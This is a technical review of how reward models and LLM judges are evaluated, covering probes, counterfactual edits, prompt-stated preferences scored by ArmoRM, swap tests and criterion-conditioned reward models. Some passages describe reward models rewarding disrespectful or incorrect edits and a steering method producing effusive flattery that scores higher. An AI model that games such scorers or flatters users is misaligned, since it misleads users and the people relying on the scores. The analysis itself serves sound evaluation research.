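Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that an attribute affects the reward. A scalar reward model computes its reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state, and a probe uses the same numbers with different weights. Suppose the internal state has two numbers, c for correctness and l for length. If the reward is 1 × c + 0 × l, length has no effect on it, but a probe with weights of 0 and 1 would still measure length exactly.

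Wang and colleagues used a real score of this kind with their HelpSteer2 reward model. The model predicts all five attributes, and they combined three of the predictions into one "goodness" score for training:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The goodness formula uses the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench. The model predicts verbosity, but the formula gives it no weight, so if the verbosity prediction rises from 1 to 4 and the other predictions stay the same, goodness doesn't change. Length can still affect goodness indirectly, for example if the helpfulness prediction rises with it.

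This distinction also limits a second method in the MRMBench paper, which is meant to find out which attributes a reward depends on. Huo and colleagues group the internal states of labeled responses and compute the centre of each group. If a new response's internal state is close to one of the centres for verbosity, they conclude that the reward relies more on verbosity. But closeness only shows that the response resembles others in that group. In the two-number example, a long response would be close to the other long ones even though length has no effect on the reward.

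The researchers also used the distances to filter responses while training a language model. Its win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5% when they discarded responses far from every centre, but was 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. Distance may therefore identify responses that the reward model scores unreliably, whatever the reward is based on.

### Changing one attribute at a time

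To find out what affects a score, a researcher needs pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. Such pairs may be hard to find in ordinary data because attributes like correctness and helpfulness usually rise and fall together, but researchers can make them by editing a response.

A good test of a verbosity head also includes edits to other attributes. For example, someone could write a short, correct answer about mitochondria and then make three more versions: one with padding, one with an error that replaces text of the same length, and one with both.

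| Version | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Short, with an error | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Padded, correct | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Padded, with an error | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Both heads score the padded versions higher, so both would pass a test that only added padding. Padding raises head A's score by 0.31 on average, while the error has no average effect on it. Head B's score rises by 0.12 with padding and falls by 0.12 with the error, so it measures correctness as much as verbosity. Correctness and length are unrelated across the four versions by design, so a correlation between them can't explain head B's result.

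Jiang and colleagues use GPT-4o to edit responses on one of 15 attributes at a time. GPT-4o picks out the words that bear on the attribute, then rewrites the response around them, making the preferred response worse on that attribute or the other response better. The reward model compares the edited response with the unedited response from the other side of the pair. If the preference flips, the edit is a counterfactual, and the attribute was probably important to the original choice. If it doesn't flip, the edit is a semifactual. The share of comparisons that flip roughly measures how sensitive the model is to each attribute.

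Jiang and colleagues applied this method to three small reward models. Only one had been trained on data about harmful requests, which allows a check on the method. On such data, making the preferred response worse flipped that model's choices most often when the edit concerned harmlessness, avoiding the question, sensitivity or neutrality. Its ranking of the 15 attributes had little in common with those of the other two models (rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.10), whose rankings were similar to each other (0.68).

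Edits can also show that a reward model made the right choice for the wrong reasons. The same model correctly preferred a response that refused to help someone bet on dog fights, but its reward for that response went up when GPT-4o made the wording disrespectful or added incorrect information. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also preferred some disrespectful edits.

Flip rates depend on the starting gap between the two scores as well as on sensitivity. The two mitochondria answers from the first section are 2.15 points apart, so an edit that lowers the better one's score by a point leaves it ahead. With a starting gap of 0.5, the same edit would flip the preference. The change in reward is more informative when comparing attributes within one model. Jiang and colleagues also checked how close the edited texts were to the originals, but a small edit can still change more than one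 attribute.

Chen and colleagues measure the two requirements in LLM judges as invariance and sensitivity. Invariance is how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it, and sensitivity is how often it changes after an edit that should. Both measures are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance but zero sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse.

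The researchers tested whether judges could tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators, rather than a language model, decided which edits made a claim go further. With the cutoffs between verdicts set so that invariance was at least 0.90, seven judges averaged 0.945 for invariance but only 0.319 for sensitivity, which means their verdicts missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Some judges may have shifted their grades slightly in response to a change without crossing a cutoff, so the sensitivity figure may understate how many changes they detected.

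The judges also treated two kinds of overclaiming differently. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". Sensitivity was 0.121 higher for scope than for certainty, and all seven judges were more sensitive to scope. A single overclaiming score would hide that difference. Verbosity could have the same problem, because its ratings cover both padding and useful detail. Researchers could test this by adding padding to some responses and useful detail of the same length to others, then checking whether the verbosity score rises equally for both.

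## Scoring a preference written into the prompt

ArmoRM has no head that scores "creative" or "uplifting", so a researcher who wants to score answers on such a preference has to include it in the text that ArmoRM reads. The researcher adds a sentence such as "Your answer should be creative as much as possible" to a question, collects answers from several methods for following preferences, and scores each answer with ArmoRM. If one method's answers get a higher average score, the researcher concludes that that method follows the preference better.

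Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet, their method for steering a language model while it writes, in this way. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the language model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it. Amulet then favours the tokens that the preference made more likely. For a token a, the size of the push is

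u(a) = α · (log π(a) − log π_base(a)),

where π(a) is the token's current probability, π_base(a) is its probability without the preference, and α is a strength setting, which the team set to 2. If the preference doubles a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the push is 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39. If the preference makes no difference, the push is zero. Amulet repeats this dozens of times per token, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting probabilities. In effect, it exaggerates whatever difference the preference makes.

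The team compared Amulet with four alternatives: the language model without the preference (the base model), the same model with the preference in its prompt, beam search, which keeps 16 candidate answers going at once, and Linear Alignment, an earlier method that makes a similar adjustment in a single step. With four language models, four sets of questions and four preferences, there were 64 settings. Amulet had the highest average score in 48 of them, including 15 of the 16 settings for "creative" but only 8 of the 16 for "verbose". Its results were best with Llama-3.1-8B:

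| Preference | Base model | Preference in prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Verbose | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Concise | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Uplifting | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

### Which output and which input

These scores come from ArmoRM's instruction-following head, presumably the general one and not the one for programming tasks, though Zhang and colleagues don't specify.

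The head's input very likely includes the preference, because the base model's scores differ between preferences, as the first section noted for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with base scores of 0.30 for "verbose" and 0.38 for "concise". The team tested four more preferences, and the base answers average 0.48 for one of them, "formal". Each average covers thousands of questions, so gaps this large can't come from chance differences between answers.

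*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns a user's preference from the user's choices between pairs of answers. It doesn't specify which head or input it uses for ArmoRM, but it says it follows *Amulet*'s evaluation method, and it prints *Amulet*'s scores next to its own. Of the 240 scores for individual question sets that both papers report, 239 are identical. The comparison makes sense only if *T-POP*'s own scores come from the same head and the same kind of input as *Amulet*'s, so they very likely do.

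Qu and colleagues' table gives Amulet average scores on Llama-3.1-8B of 0.58 for "creative" and 0.54 for "uplifting", but the individual scores average 0.56 and 0.52, as in the original paper. Correcting these averages increases T-POP's lead over Amulet on this language model from 0.0025 to about 0.0125, which is still small.

It is harder to tell what *CoSteer* (2026) measured. CoSteer uses a small language model on the user's device to steer a large one in the cloud, and only the small one has access to the user's preferences. The paper names the scorer only as "ArmoRM-8B". On the same set of questions, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.67 for "concise" and 0.80 for "uplifting". Its answers were identical in both cases because the language models always chose the most probable token, so the preference must have affected the scoring. Using a different head for each preference would produce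 such a gap, but ArmoRM doesn't have the heads for that, so the preference was most likely in the scorer's input.

Which output the CoSteer team used remains unclear. The scores are too high to look like ArmoRM's final score, which was below 0.16 for every version of the video-game answer described earlier. They are also about twice as high as the scores in the Amulet paper for the same language model, although both studies draw on the same four sets of questions:

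| Preference | Zhang and colleagues: without → with preference in prompt | *CoSteer*: without → with preference in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.89 |
| Verbose | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.69 → 0.83 |
| Concise | 0.38 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.79 |
| Uplifting | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.71 → 0.86 |

Adding the preference to the prompt hardly changes the score in one study and raises it by 0.11 to 0.19 in the other. The two teams may have used different heads or formatted the input differently, and answer length could also matter. Most of the longer sample answers in the Amulet paper break off mid-sentence at a token limit, and Qu and colleagues set their limit at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A head that predicts how well an answer follows instructions may well give unfinished answers low scores. Whatever the reason, ArmoRM scores from the two papers can't be compared with each other.

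### Why scores for different preferences aren't comparable

The score for "creative" and the score for "verbose" come from different inputs, even when the question and the answer are the same. Suppose that the score depends on the match m between the answer and the preference p in a simple way:

score = k(p) · m + b(p)

Here b(p) is how much the wording of the preference alone shifts the head's score, and k(p) is how much a better match raises it. Real scores won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows what can go wrong.

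The shift b(p) means that score levels can't be compared across preferences. Amulet scores 0.57 for "concise" and 0.44 for "verbose", but this doesn't show that its concise answers match their preference better, because the base answers' scores for the two preferences already differ by 0.08. Part of that difference may be real, since an ordinary answer of limited length may be closer to concise than to verbose. The rest may come from the wording of the preference, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

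Subtracting the base score removes the offset b(p) but not the multiplier k(p). Suppose a method raises the match from 0.4 to 0.8 for both preferences, and k(p) is 0.5 for "creative" and 0.25 for "verbose". The score then rises by 0.20 for "creative" and 0.10 for "verbose", although the method worked equally well for both. Amulet's gains on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.23 for "creative" and 0.14 for "verbose", could differ for this reason alone.

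Percentage gains are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues report a best-case gain of 79% over the base model for "creative", from 0.35 to 0.62 (rounded). If the wording had raised both scores by 0.20, the same improvement would be a gain of 49%.

Comparing methods under one preference is safer, because k and b are the same for all of them. But a higher score may still reflect a better answer rather than a closer match to the preference. In one sample from the Amulet paper, the user asks for a concise answer naming the most widely spoken language that isn't an official language of the United States. The base model first rejects Mandarin, then suggests Spanish and finally settles on Arabic. Amulet names Mandarin in one sentence. Its answer is shorter and more accurate, so a higher score wouldn't show that the head had responded to length.

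A single score for a combined preference is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show how well the answers meet each part. When Qu and colleagues asked for answers that were both creative and concise, Amulet scored 0.616 and T-POP scored 0.612, but one method's answers could have been more creative and the other's more concise.

### The case for the practice

ArmoRM is free, it gives the same text the same score every time, and the order of the answers can't affect the result. A later team can add its method to a published comparison by scoring only its own answers, as Qu and colleagues did.

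The scores also usually agree with an LLM judge. Qu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between the base model's answers and those of five other methods, including T-POP and Amulet, in 36 settings (three language models, three sets of questions and four preferences). All 180 win rates against the base model are above 50%, and T-POP's average is 94.2%. In 162 of the 180 cases (90%), the method's average ArmoRM score is also higher than the base model's. The two averages are equal to two decimal places in 15 cases, and the method's is lower in three.

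Beating the base model is an easy test, though, because the base model isn't given the preference. Adding the preference to the prompt wins 88.6% of the comparisons on average, and T-POP's 94.2% is only 5.6 points higher.

GPT-4o also simulated the user while T-POP was learning, with the same instructions it later used as the judge, so T-POP may have learned preferences specific to GPT-4o. To check this, Qu and colleagues had two other language models judge the "concise" answers from Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions. T-POP won 98.2% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and 90.9% with Qwen3-235B, so its advantage doesn't depend on GPT-4o.

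GPT-4o is a more independent check on Amulet than ArmoRM is. Zhang and colleagues chose some of Amulet's settings, including α, based on which values gave the highest ArmoRM scores for creative answers from Llama-3.1-8B. This may have raised Amulet's ArmoRM scores, particularly for that language model.

Some of the best support for this practice comes from "sycophantic", one of the four additional preferences that Zhang and colleagues tested. When asked for the best phone brand, the base model lists options by price, while Amulet's answer addresses the user as "Friend extraordinary individual such as yourself" and praises Samsung effusively. Few people would call Amulet's answer better, so a score for general quality should fall. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the average score for this preference rises from 0.34 to 0.61, the largest gain among the eight preferences. The head seems to score these answers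 highly because the user asked for flattery.

Qu and colleagues also tested T-POP with feedback that they had deliberately made worse. They reversed a growing share of the simulated user's choices while T-POP was learning to be concise, and the ArmoRM score fell as the feedback became less reliable:

| Share of choices reversed | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
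| 70% | 0.553 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| No learning | 0.451 |

This is what one would expect if the score measures how well the answers match the preference, except in the 90% row. When 90% of choices are reversed, T-POP should learn to avoid concise answers and score lower than with no learning, but it scores 0.042 higher. Some of the gain may therefore come from something other than concision, although the researchers don't report answer lengths.

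### Where ArmoRM and GPT-4o disagree

Of the 18 cases in which the ArmoRM average doesn't rise, 13 are for "verbose". The disagreement is clearest for Qwen2-7B on Personal, a set of 548 questions:

| Method | ArmoRM score, "verbose" | GPT-4o win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.31 | – |
| Preference in prompt | 0.31 | 93.3% |
| Beam search | 0.31 | 96.7% |
| Linear Alignment | 0.30 | 100% |
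| Amulet | 0.28 | 73.7% |
| T-POP | 0.43 | 90.3% |

Linear Alignment has a slightly lower ArmoRM score than the base model, yet GPT-4o chose Linear Alignment's answers every time. Amulet ranks last on both measures among the methods that try to follow the preference. Qu and colleagues took the ArmoRM scores for these earlier methods from the Amulet paper and may have generated new answers for GPT-4o to judge, so the two columns may not be based on exactly the same answers. But the two measures also disagree in the Amulet paper's own test, where GPT-4o preferred Amulet to the base model in more than 54% of comparisons in this setting, although Amulet's ArmoRM score was lower.

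The two teams also gave GPT-4o different tasks. Qu and colleagues told it to consider only the requested attribute and ignore general quality. Zhang and colleagues asked which response answered the question and fitted the preference better, "without including unnecessary or irrelevant details". That condition suits a preference for concise answers but works against one for verbose answers. Even so, Amulet beat the alternatives more often for "verbose" than for "concise" on Personal. Zhang and colleagues' prompt also combines match with quality, so a win could come from either.

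The token limit may explain part of the disagreement. When every answer stops after about 100 words, a verbose answer can't be much longer than an ordinary one, so it has to differ in style. In a sample from the Amulet paper, a user asks how to avoid travel scams and wants a verbose answer. The base model's answer begins a list of tips straight away. Amulet's answer mentions "peripatetic individuals" and the "labyrinthine world of international travel", and reaches the limit before giving any tips. A judge that considers only verbosity would probably choose Amulet's answer. A head that predicts how well an answer follows instructions may give Amulet's a low score because it doesn't answer the question.

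Human ratings could show which measure is closer to what users want, but none of the three papers includes them for these preferences. CoSteer reports ratings from five doctoral students only for its writing tasks, such as drafting abstracts and product reviews.

### The swap test

A swap test extends the earlier idea of changing the request while keeping the answer fixed. The researcher takes a short and a long answer to the same question, both correct, and scores each of them twice, once with "be concise" in the prompt and once with "be detailed". A score that measures match should put the short answer first under "be concise" and the long one first under "be detailed". Here are invented scores from three scorers:

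| Scorer | Short, "be concise" | Long, "be concise" | Short, "be detailed" | Long, "be detailed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Scorer A passes. Scorer B responds to the request, because the long answer's lead grows from 0.05 under "be concise" to 0.25 under "be detailed", but it still ranks the answers wrongly under "be concise". The request has no effect on Scorer C's ranking, because both answers score 0.10 lower under "be detailed" and the short answer leads by 0.10 either way.

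The usual comparison isn't enough, because if a new method makes answers shorter, the average score under "be concise" goes up for scorer C as well as scorer A. The base model's scores would also differ between the two requests, but that proves only that the request is in the input, not that it affects the ranking.

The size of the response can be calculated as well. Suppose the score is the sum of the match m(p, y), the general quality q(y) of answer y, and the shift b(p) from the wording. Subtract the short answer's lead under "be detailed" from its lead under "be concise":

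[s(concise, short) − s(concise, long)] − [s(detailed, short) − s(detailed, long)]

The calculation adds each answer's quality once and subtracts it once, and does the same with the shift for each request, so only the effect of match remains. The result is 0.40 for scorer A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C. A reversal is harder to get than a positive result, because the effect of match must also outweigh any difference in quality.

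*REAR*, a method for fitting answers to a stated preference without retraining, similarly scores how well an answer addresses the question separately from how well it matches the preference. A researcher could try something similar with ArmoRM by scoring each answer with and without the preference in the prompt and taking the difference.

None of the three papers reports a swap test, though Zhang and colleagues already have the answers needed for one. For every question, Amulet generated one answer meant to be concise and one meant to be verbose, and ArmoRM scored each under its own request. Scoring each under the other request as well would add only 12,880 scores per language model to the roughly 515,000 in the main comparison. "Creative" and "uplifting" have no exact opposites, but requests such as "be conventional" and "be neutral" could be used instead.

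### Tests of preference reversal

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a large dataset on the same principle. They argue that people often disagree about which answer is better because the question leaves out something important, such as the user's purpose. They therefore split context-aware preference modeling into two steps, first establishing the context and then judging the answers in it.

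They show that the error of such a scorer can't exceed the sum of two parts. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two answers in the correct context c, and let D_c be the scorer's estimate of it. If the scorer assumes some other context g, then

|Δ_c − D_g| ≤ |Δ_c − D_c| + |D_c − D_g|.

The scorer's error has two parts. The first is the error it would make even if it used the correct context, and the second is the effect of using the wrong one. Suppose a user wants concision, and the short answer is truly better by 2. The scorer would estimate 1.2 if it used this preference, but it scores the answers as if the user wanted detail and estimates −1. The first part is 0.8, the second is 2.2, and the total error is 3. Stating the preference removes the second part if the scorer takes it into account.

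To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write questions, each with two answers and two criteria, with each criterion favouring a different answer. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion asks for nutritional and historical facts and the other for the economic impact on the food industry. A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a short story about the user's situation. In small checks, people agreed with the intended choice 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for stories. A scorer that ignores the criterion or story should be right about half the time.

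| Scorer | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

UltraRM and Mistral RM, two reward models not specially trained for this task, choose correctly in most cases when the prompt includes the criterion. This is good evidence that scoring a preference written into the prompt can work. Mistral CARM is Mistral RM trained further on about 34,000 examples, most of them from the new dataset's training questions.

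The table gives accuracy on single choices, not how often a model correctly reverses its ranking when the criterion changes. UltraRM chooses wrongly 12.4% of the time when it has a criterion. A correct reversal requires getting both choices right, which UltraRM does for between 75% and 88% of questions if it is equally accurate on both criteria.

Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they kept their examples fairly easy so that the correct choice would be clear. Whether an answer discusses the pizza industry is easier to judge than its concision or creativity, which are matters of degree. Their results also don't include ArmoRM, so they don't show how well its instruction-following head would perform.

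Reward models have much more trouble when a request conflicts with what usually makes an answer good. In another test, Pitis and colleagues used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. They added an instruction that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A scorer that followed it would agree with the human choices well under half the time. UltraRM's agreement fell only slightly, from 77.1% without the instruction to 71.9% with it. Mistral RM's fell from 77.6% to 64.8% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 72.0% to 39.3%. Even Mistral CARM's fell only to 51.8%. Asking for a rambling or sycophantic answer is a milder request of this kind, so a scorer that passes a swap test on "concise" and "detailed" may still fail on "sycophantic".

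Scorers also do worse when the preference is a general description of the user. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose the answer each user would prefer. With the profile in the prompt, Mistral CARM matched 80.3% of these choices and UltraRM 74.6%. Some of the mismatches may be due to mistakes in GPT-4 Turbo's choices, since it matched only 73.8% of them when it scored the answers one at a time.

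## Reward models that are told the criterion

ArmoRM can score only the attributes that someone rated in its training data. Some newer reward models avoid this limit by taking the criterion as part of their input, in ordinary words. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, write such a model as a function

S(P, Q, X),

where P is a principle such as "use gentle teasing", Q is the prompt and X is the response. The output is a number for how well X follows P. ArmoRM offers a choice of 19 heads, whereas P can be any text, including several criteria in order of priority.

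The drawback is that the scorer has to interpret P. S(P, Q, X) takes the wording of P as input, so "concise", "brief" and "no unnecessary words" can give the same response three different scores. Renaming ArmoRM's verbosity head, by contrast, wouldn't change its scores, because the name isn't an input.

Scores for several criteria can be combined. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula,

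r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y),

where c_k is a criterion and w_k its weight. ArmoRM's final score has much the same form, but here a person can write the criteria and add new ones without further training. The scorer in *AdaPRA* (2026), which judges AI agents working on data science tasks, can even revise the criteria it receives. That may help an agent, but it makes the scores harder to use as a measurement, because the criterion can change between responses.

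Someone who adds "be creative" to the prompt of an ordinary reward model is trying to get S(P, Q, X) from a model that wasn't trained to produce it. The models below take the principle as a separate input, and it varies across their training examples.

### RewardAnything: learning from ranked lists

Yu and colleagues put together 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. For each principle and prompt, several language models wrote responses meant to follow the principle. Four LLM judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded every response from 1 to 5 and ranked them all.

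A program merged the four rankings by looking for the longest series of responses whose order at least three judges supported. In the published pseudocode, any responses left over go to the end of the list, so a response the judges disagreed about can end up below one they all considered poor.

The training set has about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. It reads the principle, the prompt and the whole list of responses, writes some reasoning, then gives each response a grade and a rank. It is trained with reinforcement learning: the model generates several evaluations of the same list and gets more reward for those closer to the judges' ranking. Swapping responses graded 5 and 2 lowers the reward more than swapping responses graded 2 and 1. When Yu and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate correct evaluations,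 its accuracy on their benchmark was 62.3%, compared with 81.9% with reinforcement learning and 71.3% for the original Qwen3-8B.

In the paper's sample output, the principle is to tease gently, and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. A serious refusal scores 1. A playful answer that hints at a plan and then warns against theft scores 5, and a playful answer that suggests legal alternatives scores 4. An answer that opens with a joke but then lists tools scores 2, partly because it helps with the theft.

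That last grade reflects quality as well as teasing. RewardAnything's instructions reserve the top grade for responses that combine perfect adherence with excellent quality, and they forbid endorsing harmful content. The sample output is also inconsistent, because its final ranking places the refusal above the answer with the tools even though the refusal has the lower grade.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a stricter prompt, which instructs an LLM judge to compare two responses on one criterion only, cite evidence from each, and declare a tie if both meet the criterion about equally well. This prompt is better for measuring a stated preference because a response gets no credit for other qualities, such as being well written.

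### RLBFF: learning from yes-or-no answers

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its principles from human comments. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 feedback data has 40,821 samples, each with two responses and up to three written comments on each response. DeepSeek-V3 extracted the principles behind these comments, each with a supporting quotation and a verdict of yes, no or partially on whether the response met it. For example, if a person complains that some code has no inline comments, the principle is "includes inline comments" and the verdict is no.

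The team discarded principles without a credible quotation and the 13.8% with a verdict of "partially". It then kept a principle only if every annotator of the response had raised nearly the same one. These steps reduced about 1.2 million principles to 33,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles, and the majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

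More than half of the distinct principles are single words, and the most common words are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". The scorer's training data therefore contains many examples of what people usually praise or criticise in a chatbot's answers, but probably far fewer of a preference such as "uplifting".

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to read a prompt, a response and a principle, and to answer only "Yes" or "No". The score is

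S = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the score is about 2.20. If both have a probability of 0.5, the score is 0. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this score has a meaningful zero, because each training response has its own correct answer. A researcher could reasonably use it to count how many responses the model classifies as concise, but would still need to check the count against people's judgments.

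The yes-or-no format does not capture degree, however. Wang and colleagues chose it because annotators find it hard to separate "concise" from "very concise", but this difference matters to someone who asks for an answer "as concise as possible". The score varies continuously, but it measures the model's confidence that the answer is yes. Suppose responses of 10 and 30 words both clearly count as concise, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. Their scores are 4.60 and 3.89, and the gap of about 0.70 does not measure how much shorter the first response is. An increase in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 would add only 0.04. A method can therefore raise the average score considerably by making the model slightly more certain about responses that were already concise.

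The team also trained a generative version, based on Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering yes or no.

### P-GenRM: inferring the criteria from a user's history

Users often don't state what they want. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generative reward model that infers it from a sample of the user's past questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model first describes the user's likely preferences for the current question, then turns that description into weighted criteria and grades the new responses against them.

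Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written with OpenAI's o3. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for choosing the response that the user chose and for inferring criteria that cover the user's known preferences. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs.

The 8-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM predicted users' choices in 72.68% of pairs from Chatbot Arena and 65.32% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset that also records what users say they want. A Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's choices together, without any user's history, reached 67.21% and 63.27%. Zhang and colleagues raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 75.92% and 68.06% by averaging 16 evaluations based on the user's own history with 8 based on similar users. Evaluations based only on similar users did worse than the Bradley–Terry model, at 66.90% and 57.65%.

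A smaller experiment in the same paper tests how well stated preferences predict choices. Without any information about the user, o3 picked the response the user had chosen in 62.42% of cases on a sample of PRISM. Adding the user's own instructions for how an AI should respond raised this to 64.24%. Also adding the user's stated weights for qualities such as factuality and creativity, and an inferred description of the user, raised it to 66.17%. The gains may be small because o3 used the instructions badly, or because general statements reveal little about what someone will want for a particular question. In either case, a score that measures a stated preference correctly may still disagree with the user's choice.

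### How much knowing the criterion helps

A good benchmark for these models needs pairs that a scorer can't rank correctly just by picking the better-written response. Four benchmarks test how well reward models adapt to different criteria, and they meet this requirement to very different degrees. They are RABench (Yu and colleagues), PrincipleBench (Wang and colleagues), RMGAP, and the benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

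| Benchmark | Size | Accuracy without the criterion | Accuracy with the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RABench | 1,002 rankings (31,806 pairs) | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| PrincipleBench | 487 pairs | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| RMGAP | 1,097 tasks with four responses each | 50% by design | 69.97% |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 pairs | 72.4–75.9% | 97.8–99.1% |

The RABench figures compare RewardAnything with a version that never saw a principle in training or testing. The PrincipleBench figures compare a Bradley–Terry model with the yes-or-no scalar model, which Wang and colleagues trained on similar data. The RMGAP figure is for the best scalar model, and the last row gives the range for Gemini 3 Flash across three subject areas. None of the four benchmarks includes ArmoRM.

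Yu and colleagues built RABench from RewardBench prompts. They produced the responses and rankings in the same way as their training data, using ten language models to write the responses. Two people then checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. The checkers agreed 89% of the time (κ = 0.57). However, they assessed finished rankings, and people may accept a plausible order that they wouldn't have produced themselves.

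GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 82.5%, followed by RewardAnything at 81.9% and DeepSeek-V3 at 80.7%. These results partly measure agreement among the judges, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 helped write the labels and RewardAnything was trained on labels by the same four judges. Three scalar models scored lower. FsfairX, which is almost certainly the model behind ArmoRM's backbone, reached 71.4%, GRM-Llama3.2-3B 64.8%, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 63.0%.

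The version of RewardAnything without principles did better than two of those three. A likely reason is that the ten models that wrote the responses differ widely in ability, and the stronger ones tend to write better answers and follow principles more closely. FsfairX's 71.4% is therefore weak evidence that it takes the principle into account.

Some other scores on RABench may be too low. If a scorer's rankings have no ties, its pairwise accuracy should equal (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. The published figures fit this formula for most models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of 0.601 implies an accuracy of 80%, while the table lists 72.8%. The original Qwen3-8B should have 76.5%, but is listed at 71.3%. Perhaps some of these two models' outputs were unreadable and counted as errors. In that case, up to half of RewardAnything's improvement over Qwen3-8B could come from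 producing output in the right format.

**PrincipleBench** has the best labels of the four benchmarks, since people wrote them directly. Three annotators had marked whether each response had any of seven faults, such as repetition, irrelevant information or missing key information. Wang and colleagues used only labels that all three agreed on, and only pairs in which one response had the fault and the other didn't.

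PrincipleBench doesn't cover preferences that only some users have, such as for more detail or a particular tone. It tests for faults such as repetition, errors and omissions, which almost any user would want a response to avoid, so a reward model gains little from being told which fault to look for. The model that was told the criterion scored 2.1 points higher than the one that wasn't, a difference of ten pairs out of 487. It did better on repetition (100% against 89.7%) and irrelevant information (94.9% against 89.8%), and slightly worse on accuracy (89.4% against 91.5%).

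All the generative models scored below all the scalar ones. Wang and colleagues' own generative model reached 83.8% and RewardAnything 73.5%. The researchers suspect that reasoning models focus too much on whether a response is correct. Models that compare responses directly also face a stricter test. They must choose correctly with the responses in both orders, so random guessing would succeed only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a scalar model. The stricter test doesn't explain the 83.8% score, because that model scores each response separately.

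The RMGAP benchmark works like a swap test with four responses and four requests, so a scorer that ranks the responses the same way for every request gets exactly half the pairs right. The requests describe a situation instead of naming a style, so the scorer also has to work out what style the situation calls for. Zhou and Li had language models filter the material and checked a random 20% by hand.

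The test covered 24 configurations of reward models and LLM judges. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, performed at about chance, getting 50.01% of pairs right and picking the best of four responses 25.15% of the time. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the only model in the test with separate attribute heads, got 67.33%, compared with 64.66% for the scalar model it builds on. Extra heads and a gate may help a little when preferences vary, although URM's additional training could also explain the difference.

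RMGAP is a weaker test of extreme requests for length. Its "terse" responses average 528 tokens and its "verbose" ones 1,117, so a scorer can do well without recognising a very short answer. Coarse grades also caused a problem, because ties count as errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to grade each response from 1 to 10, got only 30.00% of pairs right. Whole-number grades produce many ties, so a grader can fall below 50% even if it seldom prefers the wrong response.

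**Personalized RewardBench.** Ma and colleagues started from real users' questions, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the list and another that avoided it. In one item, a doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The student's list includes communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The preferred response recommends an open conversation in which the student proposes a new direction. The other advises shifting the research towards more exciting topics and says little about the supervisor.

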